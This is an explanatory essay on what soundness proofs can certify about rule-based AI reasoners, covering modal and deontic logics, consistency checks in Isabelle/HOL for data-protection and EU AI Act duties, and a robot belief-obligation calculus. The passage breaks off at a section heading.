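# Formal verification of rule-based reasoning in AI systems: what soundness proofs can certify

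## What a soundness proof guarantees and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a written description of what it should do. Computer scientists began publishing such proofs in the 1960s, for programs of a few lines. They have since verified the seL4 operating-system kernel and most of CompCert, a C compiler.

A rule-based AI system stores facts and instructions as formulas of a logic and draws conclusions by applying fixed rules to them. It might work out which duties a company has under data-protection law, whether a robot may hand over a medicine, or whether a software agent may open a file. The theorem to prove for such a system is soundness, which means that the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This theorem is about the logic, but a hospital or a regulator wants to know about the machine. The soundness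 theorem is one of five conditions that must hold for the guarantee to apply to the machine.

### Formulas, derivations and models

A formula is an expression built from simple statements according to a fixed grammar. If *p* stands for "the door is locked" and *q* for "the guard may leave", then *p* → *q* is the formula "if the door is locked, the guard may leave", and ¬*p* is "the door is not locked". A rule permits a step from formulas of certain shapes to a formula of another shape. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, permits the step from A and A → B to B, whatever A and B are. A derivation is a finite list of formulas in which every line is a premise, an axiom (a formula the system accepts without proof) or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A computer can check a derivation because doing so doesn't require knowing what the letters mean.

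Formulas get their meaning from models. A model is a mathematical structure in which each formula is true or false, such as one row of a truth table for the small language above. The intended model is the model, or class of models, that the designers take to represent the situation the system reasons about, here the real building and its door. An argument is valid over a class of models if its conclusion is true in every model in the class where its premises are all true. A set of rules is *sound* for the class if every argument it can derive is valid over the class, and *complete* if it can derive every argument that is valid over the class.

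Soundness and completeness are independent, as an exercise in the online textbook *Logic 2* shows with toy proof methods. If every sentence counts as a proof of itself, the method is complete, because every valid sentence has a proof, but unsound, because every false sentence has one too. If only sentences of the form "necessarily, A or not A" count as proofs of themselves, the method is sound but leaves nearly all valid sentences without a proof. Incompleteness matters for safety because an action may be forbidden even when a checker with sound but incomplete rules fails to derive that it is.

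### Possible worlds

Truth tables cannot handle "the guard believes that the door is locked". Two statements may both be true while the guard believes only one of them, so the truth value of A does not settle the truth value of "the guard believes A". The usual remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* sets out in detail, is to evaluate formulas at many possible worlds instead of one. A *frame* is a non-empty set of worlds together with an accessibility relation, written *w*R*v* when world *v* is accessible from world *w*. A model adds to the frame a list of which simple statements are true at which worlds. The language gets one new symbol, the box, with one clause:

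□A is true at *w* exactly when A is true at every world *v* such that *w*R*v*.

The diamond ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, and it is true at *w* when A is true at some accessible world.

The meaning of the box depends on the meaning of accessibility. If the accessible worlds are those that fit everything an agent knows, □A means "the agent knows that A". If they are those that fit everything it believes, □A means "the agent believes that A". For obligation, the accessible worlds are the morally acceptable variants of the present one, where people do what they ought, and □A means "it is obligatory that A". Logics of obligation, permission and prohibition are called deontic logics. Many writers replace the box with K, B or O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) adds a subscript for the agent who knows or believes.

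The weakest system in common use is K, named after the logician Saul Kripke. It extends ordinary propositional logic with the distribution axiom, □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and the rule of necessitation: if A is a theorem (a formula that can be derived without premises), then so is □A. Stronger systems add axioms, and each of the usual axioms matches a condition on accessibility.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility | With the box read as belief |
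|---|---|---|---|
| D | □A → ◇A | serial: from every world, some world is accessible | nobody believes both a statement and its denial |
| T | □A → A | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | whatever someone believes is true |
| 4 | □A → □□A | transitive: if *w*R*v* and *v*R*u*, then *w*R*u* | whoever believes something believes that they believe it |
| 5 | ◇A → □◇A | Euclidean: if *w*R*v* and *w*R*u*, then *v*R*u* | whoever does not believe something believes that they do not |

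According to *Logic 2*, every instance of T is valid on a frame if and only if the frame is reflexive. The textbook adopts T for knowledge because nobody can know a falsehood. T is plainly wrong for obligation, since people do not always do what they ought. The basic deontic system is therefore K with D, which rules out conflicting duties but has paradoxes of its own.

Two combinations recur throughout the literature on reasoning agents, S5 (K with T and 5) and KD45 (K with D, 4 and 5). The course slides *Epistemic logics* introduce S5 as "the" logic of knowledge and KD45 as "the" logic of belief, with the quotation marks in the original. That caution is warranted. In S5, an agent who does not know something always knows that it does not, which is often untrue of people. In all of these systems, even K, necessitation and distribution imply that an agent knows every theorem and every consequence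 of what it knows. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. A common response is to read the box as *implicit* knowledge, meaning whatever follows from what the agent knows, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Implicit knowledge is different from a program's list of stored beliefs, which is usually much shorter.

### Why the system K is sound

The soundness theorem for K states that every theorem of K is true at every world of every model. Its short proof shows where assumptions about accessibility come in. Uzquiano's *Axiomatic Derivations* defines a derivation in K as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier lines by modus ponens or necessitation. So it is enough to show that the axioms are true at every world of every model and that both rules preserve this property. The logic notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove the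 theorem this way, by induction on the length of the derivation.

Tautologies of propositional logic are true at each world by their truth tables. For the distribution axiom, suppose that □(A → B) and □A are both true at a world *w*. Then A → B and A are both true at every world accessible from *w*, so B is true at every such world. Therefore □B is true at *w*, and the axiom holds.

It remains to check the rules. If A and A → B are on earlier lines, then by the induction hypothesis both are true at every world of every model, and so B is too. If A is on an earlier line, then A is true at every world of every model, including all the worlds accessible from *w*, so □A is true at *w*, which completes the proof.

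The argument used no property of accessibility, so K is sound for all models. A stronger system needs one more check for each added axiom, using the corresponding condition in the table. For T, if □A is true at *w* and *w* is accessible from itself, then A is true at *w*. For D, if □A is true at *w* and some *v* is accessible from *w*, then A is true at *v*, so ◇A is true at *w*.

A conclusion C follows from premises P and Q when the formula (P ∧ Q) → C is a theorem, where ∧ means "and". Necessitation applies only to theorems, because no sound rule leads from the premise "it is raining" to "the agent knows that it is raining".

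### One derivation, two readings

Suppose that a security robot stores the formula □*p*, with *p* for "the door is locked", and reasons as follows.

1. □*p* (premise)
2. □*p* → *p* (axiom T)
3. *p* (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)

It then drives off. If the box is read as knowledge, every step of the reasoning is sound. The models are reflexive, so axiom T (□p → p) is valid over them, and the conclusion is true wherever the premise is.

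If the box is read as belief, the same three lines can go wrong in a model with only two worlds. At the actual world *w*, the door is open, so *p* is false. At world *v*, the door is locked, so *p* is true. From both *w* and *v*, only *v* is accessible, which means the robot has ruled out the actual world. This relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, so the model is a KD45 model. At *w*, □*p* is true because *p* holds at the only accessible world, but *p* itself is false, so axiom T fails and the robot leaves with the door open.

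Adding an arrow from *w* to itself repairs the model. □*p* is then false at *w*, because *p* fails at *w* and *w* is now accessible from itself. The derivation is sound again, but its premise is false. Declaring that the box means knowledge therefore doesn't solve the designer's problem in practice, since a robot with a faulty lock sensor will store □*p* under either reading. The robot has used an axiom that does not hold if the box means belief, while reading the box as knowledge makes the axiom valid but the stored premise false.

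### From the theorem to a running system

The conclusions and actions of a running system inherit the guarantee only if all five of the following hold.

1. *The rules are sound.* Textbook authors have slipped up even here. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, recalls that logicians took many attempts to get the rules for "all" and "some" right, and that many published versions let through invalid reasoning. The trouble often lay in substitution. Wherever there are at least two objects, it is true that for every *x* there is a *y* different from *x*. Put *y* in place of *x* without renaming anything, and the result is that some *y* is different from itself.

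2. *The intended model lies inside the class that the proof covers.* Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, mentions cyclists at automatic traffic lights. Metal detectors under the road trigger the change of signal, and a bicycle has too little iron in it to set them off. A proof that everyone who waits gets a green light could be flawless for all junctions where the detectors register whatever is waiting. A junction with a bicycle is not one of them.

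3. *The premises are true in the intended model.* On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the station's radar signals. Given the premise that echoes of this sort come from missiles, the alarm was the right conclusion. In a later incident that Smith also recounts, an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated attack on a computer that then happened to go into live service.

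4. *The program derives only by the rules.* In another American warning system a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles. Software can do the equivalent, for instance if a programmer lets necessitation loose on stored facts, so that "the door is locked" turns into "the guard knows that the door is locked". McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists further places where a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may break, its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler may mistranslate, and the proof checker may have a bug.

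5. *The derivation covers the outputs and actions that matter.* McCarthy imagines a control-tower program that clears an aircraft to land once the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program issues its clearances in that order is a mathematical question about its text. Whether the aircraft land safely depends also on the sensors, the radio link, the obedience of the pilots, the condition of the planes and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system.

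Whether a failed assumption puts the intended model outside the class or makes a premise false depends partly on where the designers recorded the assumption. The designers of the traffic light could have written "whatever waits at the junction sets off the detector" as a premise, and the bicycle would then have made that premise false. The choice still matters because premises are in a file that people can read, while restrictions on the class of models are often in the definitions of a paper that the system's operator has never opened.

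### Vacuous guarantees

Soundness guarantees that a derived conclusion is true in every model where the premises are true. If no such model exists, the guarantee is vacuous, because every conclusion follows from the premises.

Two conflicting instructions are enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose a robot is told O*d* ("it is obligatory to deliver the parcel") and O¬*d* ("it is obligatory not to deliver the parcel"), perhaps by two different managers. From O*d*, axiom D yields "it is permitted to deliver the parcel", which in deontic logic abbreviates ¬O¬*d*. The robot now has both O¬*d* and its negation. The formula A → (¬A → B) is a tautology for any B, so two uses of modus ponens yield B, whether B is "the parcel has arrived" or "it is obligatory to cut the power". Each step is sound, and the program has followed the rules exactly. Dropping D helps only a little, because K alone still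 derives O*B* for every B. Everything becomes obligatory, although it no longer follows that everything is true.

The standard precaution against a vacuous guarantee is to give at least one model, within the class the proof covers, that satisfies all the premises at once. This does not show that the intended model satisfies them, which is a question about the world.

A guarantee can also be empty because the specification excludes no behaviour, even if the proof's premises all hold. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it.

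### The objection that a proof never reaches the world

Ladkin offered his one-step proof as a refutation of James Fetzer, a philosopher who had argued that program verification is impossible. Barwise recounts an earlier objection to the field, made in 1979 by the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, that hardly anyone reads and checks proofs about programs the way mathematicians check one another's. Smith's argument, made three years before Fetzer's, was about models.

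Smith spoke at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war about systems that might launch missiles with no time for human judgment. He argued that designers begin with a model in the everyday sense, a limited way of conceiving the situation that ignores most of it. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A correctness proof then shows that whatever obeys the program satisfies the specification, but it doesn't address how the model relates to the world. The computer acts in the world, which includes things the model may omit, such as the rising moon. Simulation does not help, in his view, because it runs on the same kind of model. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

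His example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The proof was correct, but the specification did not exclude 1. If the programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still satisfies it.

Unlike Smith, who worried about models, Fetzer (1988) focused on the difference between algorithms and running programs in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that deduction applies to an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical cause of physical effects, so we can learn what it will do only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

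Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous and denying that anyone in the field had ever claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. In his answer, printed below the letter, Fetzer pointed to the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction alone, and Barwise quoted the passage as the founding statement of the field. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, then wrote to Barwise that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise agreed, and replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical object that represents them.

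Despite the insults, the two sides largely agree. Barwise treats verification as applied mathematics, like predicting an orbit, and warns against confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he calls the "Fallacy of Identification". McCarthy also calls verification a branch of applied mathematics, and Fetzer protested in a newsgroup post that he had consistently allowed it under that description. Fetzer's remaining claim, which is true and fairly modest, is that whether a physical machine follows the rules is an empirical question. The fourth condition therefore never becomes a theorem about the machine itself. Smith's argument goes deeper because it concerns the intended model, the premises and the coverage of actions, and better chips would not help with any of these.

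The usual reply is that a proof makes the remaining assumptions explicit, so that people can check them by other means. Smith accepts much of this, writing that attempting a proof typically exposes bugs and forces people to spell out the model on which the program and specification rest. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that every simplifying assumption has to be dealt with somehow, though not necessarily by proof. He reports that the developers of the seL4 kernel still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it leaves out, timing, integration with other software, and whether the kernel's interface is the one people intended. He adds that bugs do not seem to turn up in the verified code itself. His evidence is one kernel and one compiler, both built by specialists, so it supports the method more than it supports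 any particular user's application of it.

McCarthy's control tower example shows the limit of this reply. A proof brings out only the assumptions needed for the claim being proved. If someone had proved that the Thule system raises an alarm whenever the radar receives a certain pattern, no assumption about the moon would have come up, because the claim is only about patterns and alarms. Smith is right about that proof. To prove that the system raises an alarm *only when missiles are coming*, someone would have had to write down the premise that nothing else produces the pattern. That premise would have been false, but an astronomer could have read it and disputed it.

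## Data-protection duties in two deontic logics

A smart home continuously collects data about its residents, so the company that runs it has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, want such systems to check their own compliance. Their framework, LogiKEy, adds a separate reasoner that assesses the critical actions a system's planner suggests before the system carries them out. Someone has to choose a deontic logic for this reasoner and write the law in it. The paper tries two logics on the same four sentences.

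1. The company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep the data.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Sentences 1 and 2 paraphrase Articles 5 and 17 of the GDPR. Sentence 3 stands for an agreement with the customer, and sentence 4 is a fact. Sentence 2 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which takes effect when someone has violated another obligation. Nothing in the list looks contradictory.

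### The contradiction in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic is the system K plus axiom D, with O in place of the box. Let *l* stand for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases Peter's data". The paper's formulas also quantify over people and data items, and use the fact that Peter is European to derive that the GDPR protects his data. Without these details, the derivation of the contradiction takes eight lines.

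1. O*l* (sentence 1)
2. O(*l* → ¬*e*) (sentence 3)
3. O¬*e* (distribution, from lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬*l* (sentence 4)
5. ¬*l* → O*e* (sentence 2)
6. O*e* (modus ponens, from lines 4 and 5)
7. O*e* → ¬O¬*e* (axiom D)
8. ¬O¬*e* (modus ponens, from lines 6 and 7)

Lines 3 and 8 contradict each other. Benzmüller and colleagues ran the example in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs). Its model finder, Nitpick, found no model of the premises, and an automated prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company must erase the data, that it must keep the data, and that it is obligatory to kill Mary, whom the four sentences never mention.

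The proof that the company must erase the data uses only the erasure duty, the violation and the facts about Peter. An operator who asked only whether the data must be erased would see nothing wrong with it. The proof that the company must keep the data does not use the violation. An operator will notice the problem only by asking both questions or running a consistency check.

The paper asserts the three duties at every possible world but the violation only at the actual world, which keeps the test fair. If it asserted the violation everywhere, *l* would be false at every accessible world, which gives O¬*l* and directly contradicts sentence 1. That contradiction would come from careless encoding and would tell us nothing about contrary-to-duty obligations.

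Soundness held throughout. If all four formulas were true at some world *w* of a serial model, some world *v* would be accessible from *w*. Lines 1 and 2 would make *l* and *l* → ¬*e* true at *v*, so *e* would be false there, but line 6 would make *e* true there. So no serial model makes all four formulas true at any world, and the soundness guarantee is vacuous for these premises. The third of the five conditions fails because at least one of the four formulas is false in the intended model, whatever that model is. The four English sentences could easily all be true, so the formulas must misrepresent them.

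### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the general pattern in 1963 with four statements about a man named Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". The first sentence is O*g* and the fourth is ¬*g*, but the O can go either outside or inside each of the two conditionals, which gives four combinations. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) reports what Isabelle's tools returned for all four.

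| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | the four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | the third follows from the first |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | the second follows from the fourth |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | both redundancies at once |

The data-protection formulas have the same form as the first row, except that lawful processing replaces going and keeping the data replaces telling.

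Redundancy, like contradiction, shows that a formula doesn't capture the meaning of its sentence. If sentence 2 is formalized as O(¬*l* → *e*), it follows from O*l* alone, and so does O(¬*l* → ¬*e*). The formula for the erasure duty therefore adds nothing, and the violation doesn't trigger any duty to erase.

In the third row, sentence 3 becomes *l* → O¬*e*. This makes the set consistent, and the company still has to erase Peter's data, so a program used only to compute the company's current duty would get the right answer. However, *l* → O¬*e* is true simply because *l* is false, and "if the company has processed the data lawfully, it must publish the data" is true for the same reason. Also, O*l* and O*e* imply O(*l* ∧ *e*), so in every ideal world the company processes Peter's data lawfully and erases it, although it has agreed to keep lawfully processed data.

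### Conditional obligation in system E

The usual remedy is to make the condition part of the operator. O(ψ/φ) means "ψ is obligatory, given φ", and logics with this two-place operator are called dyadic. Benzmüller and colleagues use system E, which goes back to the logician Lennart Åqvist. Its models replace the accessibility relation with a betterness relation, where *s* ⪰ *t* means that world *s* is at least as good as world *t*. The best φ-worlds are the φ-worlds that are at least as good as every φ-world. The central clause is:

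O(ψ/φ) is true exactly when ψ is true at all the best φ-worlds.

An unconditional obligation Oψ is short for O(ψ/⊤), where ⊤ is a formula true everywhere. The box of E means "it is settled that" and requires truth at every world. Parent proved that the rules of E are sound and complete for the class of all such models, which answered a question Åqvist had left open. Requiring every world to be at least as good as itself, or any two worlds to be comparable, doesn't change which formulas are valid.

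The duties become O(*l*/⊤), O(*e*/¬*l*) and O(¬*e*/*l*), and the violation is again asserted only at the actual world. The duties no longer conflict, because the second concerns the best worlds with unlawful processing and the third the best worlds with lawful processing. A model with four worlds is enough to satisfy all of these formulas.

| World | Processing | Peter's data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
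| 1 | lawful | kept | best |
| 2 | lawful | erased | second |
| 3 | unlawful | erased | third |
| 4 (actual) | unlawful | kept | worst |

In the best of the four worlds, the data is processed lawfully and kept. In the best world with unlawful processing, the data is erased. If Mary is alive in all four worlds, killing her is not obligatory, whether or not the company has broken the law.

Nitpick found a model of the encoded premises, which shows that they are consistent, because contradictory premises have no model. The provers ran out of time trying to derive a contradiction, which fits this result but proves nothing by itself. Nitpick also found a countermodel to the claim that killing Mary is obligatory.

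That result is weaker evidence than it seems, though. E places no conditions on the betterness relation, so some of its models have no best worlds. In one such model, no world is at least as good as any world, including itself. When there are no best worlds, "all the best worlds are ψ-worlds" is true for every ψ, so everything is obligatory. Any list of conditional duties therefore passes the consistency test in E, even "keep the data" together with "erase the data". The countermodel about Mary is stronger evidence, because it must contain a best world where she lives. Stronger systems exclude some of these models, for example by requiring betterness to be transitive and ruling out infinite sequences of ever better worlds.

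### Whether to keep or erase the data

The paper used the provers to check whether the company should erase the data and whether it should keep the data, but only in standard deontic logic, not in E. Whether the company should keep the data can be determined in E in three steps.

1. From O(¬*e*/*l*), E derives O(*l* → ¬*e*/⊤). This uses an axiom that moves part of a condition into the obligation.
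2. The first duty is O(*l*/⊤).
3. The distribution axiom for conditional obligation then gives O(¬*e*/⊤), an unconditional duty to keep Peter's data.

The table of worlds confirms this, as the company keeps the data in the best world. E also contains the duty O(*e*/¬*l*), to erase the data if the processing was unlawful. The two duties are consistent, but a smart home that has processed data unlawfully must either keep the data or erase it. It should clearly erase it, because the second duty takes the unlawful processing into account. E has no rule for making this choice, since O(*e*/¬*l*) and ¬*l* do not imply O*e*. A programmer therefore has to make sure that the system always includes the known facts in the condition of its query. A system that queries its unconditional duties will obtain a correct proof that it must keep the data it processed unlawfully. In terms of the five conditions,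 the derivation would be sound but would not cover the action.

Adding the formula □¬*l*, which declares the violation settled, leaves no world with lawful processing. O(*l*/⊤) can then be true only if there are no best worlds, which makes everything obligatory again. E also needs the new formulas. With the old ones, the company would have unconditional duties both to keep and to erase the data, so the only models would be those without a best world. The formulas would no longer be contradictory, but they would still imply a duty to kill Mary.

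### Embedding a logic in higher-order logic

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in support for system E. It works in higher-order logic, or HOL, a classical logic in which one can quantify over functions and properties as well as over individuals. LogiKEy adds new logics by defining their semantics inside HOL, a technique called semantical embedding. A formula of E becomes a function that assigns a truth value to each world. In the notation λ*w*. …, which stands for the function that takes *w* to whatever follows the dot, negation and conditional obligation become:

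¬φ = λ*w*. ¬(φ *w*)

O(ψ/φ) = λ*w*. ∀*v*. (φ *v* ∧ ∀*u*. (φ *u* → *v* ⪰ *u*)) → ψ *v*

In the first line, the negation on the left belongs to E and the one on the right to HOL. The second line restates the clause about best worlds. A formula is valid when its function returns "true" at every world. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines. With it, any prover or model finder for HOL can be used on questions about E.

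The embedding is *faithful* if a formula is valid in all models of E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Proving faithfulness rules out some mistakes. For example, if a programmer forgot to require that the best φ-worlds be φ-worlds, O(φ/φ) would stop being valid and the proof would fail. But the proof would still succeed if the programmer wrote ⪰ the wrong way round, so that "best" picked out the worst worlds. The class of all models contains the reversal of every model in it, so the same formulas would be valid.

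The provers reason in HOL from the embedding's definitions, so they never need the axioms of E. The soundness of the running system therefore depends on HOL (whose consistency is a separate question), on Isabelle's checking and on the faithfulness of the embedding. Isabelle calls external provers to search for proofs but reconstructs each proof with its own trusted methods, so a bug in an external prover should not produce a false theorem.

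Researchers proved faithfulness for E with pen and paper. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) shows how Isabelle can prove such results almost automatically. It embeds propositional modal logic in two styles. The *deep* style stores formulas as data and defines truth in a model step by step, as a textbook does. The *shallow* style, which has a lighter and a heavier version, turns formulas directly into functions, as above. Isabelle then proves by induction on the structure of formulas that all three embeddings agree, using proof scripts of a few words.

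Benzmüller also compared how well automation worked on 38 valid and 5 invalid statements. The provers proved 36 of the valid statements with the lighter shallow embedding, 34 with the heavier one, which carries the whole model in every formula, and 33 with the deep embedding. These differences are small, and he calls the experiments inconclusive. The case for having both styles is that a shallow embedding is easier to reason with and a deep one is easy to compare with the textbook, though someone still has to make that comparison. The automated proofs cover only propositional modal logic, and he presents replacing pen-and-paper proofs for other logics as a future possibility.

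### Who decides which models are intended

No theorem about E or its embedding shows that betterness models represent data-protection law. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for quite some time and want users to choose. In their method, designers explore what a logic implies and revise it if the results don't match their expectations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto defend the approach against the charge that it makes classical logic the standard for judging all others. They reply that HOL is a practical choice because it is expressive and has good provers, and that every embedded logic stays open to revision.

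Expectations are a reasonable guide to choosing a logic when everyone shares them. Nobody thinks a data breach creates a duty to kill Mary, so a logic that implies this duty is unsuitable. But the reasoner is most useful when the answer is not obvious, and in those cases designers have no agreed answer to test the logic against. The second of the five conditions, that the intended model lies in the class covered by the proof, then depends on an argument about what obligations are.

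The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a different logic expressly for contrary-to-duty obligations. Instead of ranking worlds, their models use a function that lists what is obligatory in each context, where a context is a set of worlds. They also distinguish worlds that are actually possible from those that are only potentially possible, and ideal obligations from actual ones. The logic thus addresses what someone should do now that the ideal is out of reach, a question that E leaves to the programmer. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) embeds this logic and proves the embedding faithful. Since E also has a faithful embedding, faithfulness cannot decide the choice between the two logics.

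In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) had already run the data-protection example in the rival logic, using exactly the same formulas as in standard deontic logic. The provers derived the duty to erase the data. Nitpick found a model of the premises and countermodels to the duty to keep the data and to a duty to kill the boss, who had Mary's role in this version. Unlike the later test of E, this experiment tested the practical question, and the answer was as expected.

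The logic has a serious flaw, however. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, showed that one of its conditions clashes with the others. Three of the conditions are enough to see the trouble:

- Only the part of a duty that lies inside the context matters.
- A duty in a narrow context carries over to a wider one in the form "either fulfil the duty or be outside the narrow context".
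- A duty in a wide context persists in any narrower one where people can still fulfil it.

Suppose that A is obligatory in general, and let B be anything that could be true while A is false. The third condition keeps A obligatory in the narrower context "A or not B". The second condition then makes "A or B" obligatory in general. The third condition also makes "A or B" obligatory in the context "not A", where B can still be true. There, "A or B" amounts to B, so the first condition makes B obligatory given that A is violated.

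If some world contains both unlawful processing and the killing of the boss, then killing him is obligatory given unlawful processing. The 2018 experiment didn't reveal this because it tested only for an unconditional duty to kill him. Kjos-Hanssen writes that Carmo and Jones saw that combining the three conditions could cause problems but kept them all. Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) also deals with the collapse of all distinctions between duties.

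The four-world table shows that E avoids this particular result, but E leaves the final step to the programmer. Carmo and Jones try to take that step inside the logic, which is more ambitious and probably the right aim for a system that acts. Until a repaired version of their logic passes both the conditional and unconditional tests, E is the safer choice, provided that every query contains the relevant facts.

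### The EU AI Act as a larger test

Four sentences are a small sample of the law. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) identify the logical features that a full encoding of the Act would need. They found obligations, prohibitions and permissions, as well as contrary-to-duty obligations, duties of particular agents, beliefs, time limits, exceptions and vague terms such as "strictly necessary". A single sentence often contains several of these.

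Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the systems comply with the law, and Article 20 requires corrective action when a system does not. The GDPR example has the same pattern. The paper encoded selected cases in the logic of Carmo and Jones, and the tools again found the premises consistent, derived the expected duties and refuted a duty to kill everyone. For the prohibitions in Article 5, the provers confirmed that a sample system was prohibited, and Nitpick found a countermodel when the system's description left out some of the relevant facts.

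However, Lawniczak and Benzmüller completed Chisholm's pattern by adding their own premise that the provider of a compliant system must *not* take corrective action. In a footnote, they acknowledge a comment that "need not" may be a better reading. Under "must not", a provider who improves a compliant system breaks the law. A consistency check can't detect this error, because the false premise is consistent with the rest.

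Duties of particular agents were harder to formalise. Under Article 36, for example, a failure by a notified body (an organisation that assesses AI systems for conformity) creates a duty for the authority that supervises it. The paper embedded a logic of agency, time and obligation, but Nitpick found no model of it, presumably because the logic has only infinite models and Nitpick searches for finite ones. Two extensions of the logic of Carmo and Jones did slightly better. One gave each type of agent its own obligation operator, and Nitpick found models with at most two worlds. The other used a single operator that takes the agent as an argument, and Nitpick found models with only one world, where what happens and what ought to happen can hardly differ. Finding a model is the standard precaution against a vacuous guarantee, and for these logics it is either impossible with Nitpick or very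 weak evidence.

The experiments did not cover beliefs, although Article 20 depends on them. Its duty applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not conform, while the encoding applies the duty whenever the system does not conform. The encoding therefore imposes a duty to act on a provider who has a faulty system but no reason to suspect a fault, which Article 20 does not. It also omits the duty that the article imposes on a provider with good but misleading evidence of a fault. To represent the article correctly, a logic has to combine obligation with belief.

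## A robot calculus that combines belief and obligation

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) can express duties that depend on what someone believes, such as the duty in Article 20. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute use it to model ethical reasoning for robots. They define it by rules and reject possible worlds as an account of what its operators mean. This difference from the logics of the previous section matters for soundness.

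### Operators and rules

The core of DCEC is the event calculus, a theory of how events change the world. A fluent is a property that can change, such as "the door is locked". The formula holds(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* is true at time *t*, and happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* occurs at *t*. Axioms specify which events initiate or terminate which fluents.

DCEC adds operators for mental states, each with an agent and a time. K(*a*, *t*, φ), B(*a*, *t*, φ) and I(*a*, *t*, φ) mean that agent *a* knows, believes or intends φ at time *t*. Obligation is conditional, as in system E. O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) means that at *t*, if φ holds, *a* ought to make χ true. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) lists the rules, three of which matter most here.

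1. From K(*a*, *t*, φ), infer φ.
2. From B(*a*, *t*₁, Γ), where Γ is a set of formulas that together prove φ, infer B(*a*, *t*₂, φ) for any *t*₂ from *t*₁ onwards. Knowledge has a matching rule.
3. From B(*a*, *t*, φ), B(*a*, *t*, O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ)) and O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ), infer that *a* intends χ.

The third rule derives intentions, a step that system E left to the programmer. If the smart-home company believes that it has processed Peter's data unlawfully, and it both has a duty to erase the data in that case and believes it has that duty, then it intends to erase the data. The agreement to keep lawfully processed data produces no intention, because the company doesn't believe that it processed the data lawfully. Likewise, a provider that doesn't suspect a fault in its faulty system forms no intention to correct it, which matches how such a provider is treated under Article 20.

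*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a shorter version of this rule in a smaller fragment of the calculus. In this version, B(*a*, φ) and B(*a*, O(*a*, φ, ψ)) together imply G(*a*, ψ), meaning that *a* has ψ as a goal. This version does not require the obligation to exist, so a robot that wrongly believes it must cut the power acquires the goal of cutting it.

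The second rule can give contradictory beliefs to a robot that corrects its mistakes. Suppose a care robot believes at nine o'clock that a patient took her eight o'clock tablet. At ten it finds the tablet on the floor and believes she did not take it. The rule carries the first belief forward, so at ten the robot believes a contradiction. By the same rule it then believes everything else, including that it ought to perform every action. The 2017 version of the third rule keeps most of these beliefs from becoming intentions because it also requires a real obligation. The 2019 version lacks this safeguard. Deleting the formula for the nine o'clock belief would help, but it would remove a true statement about what the robot believed at nine.

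### Keeping substitution out of beliefs

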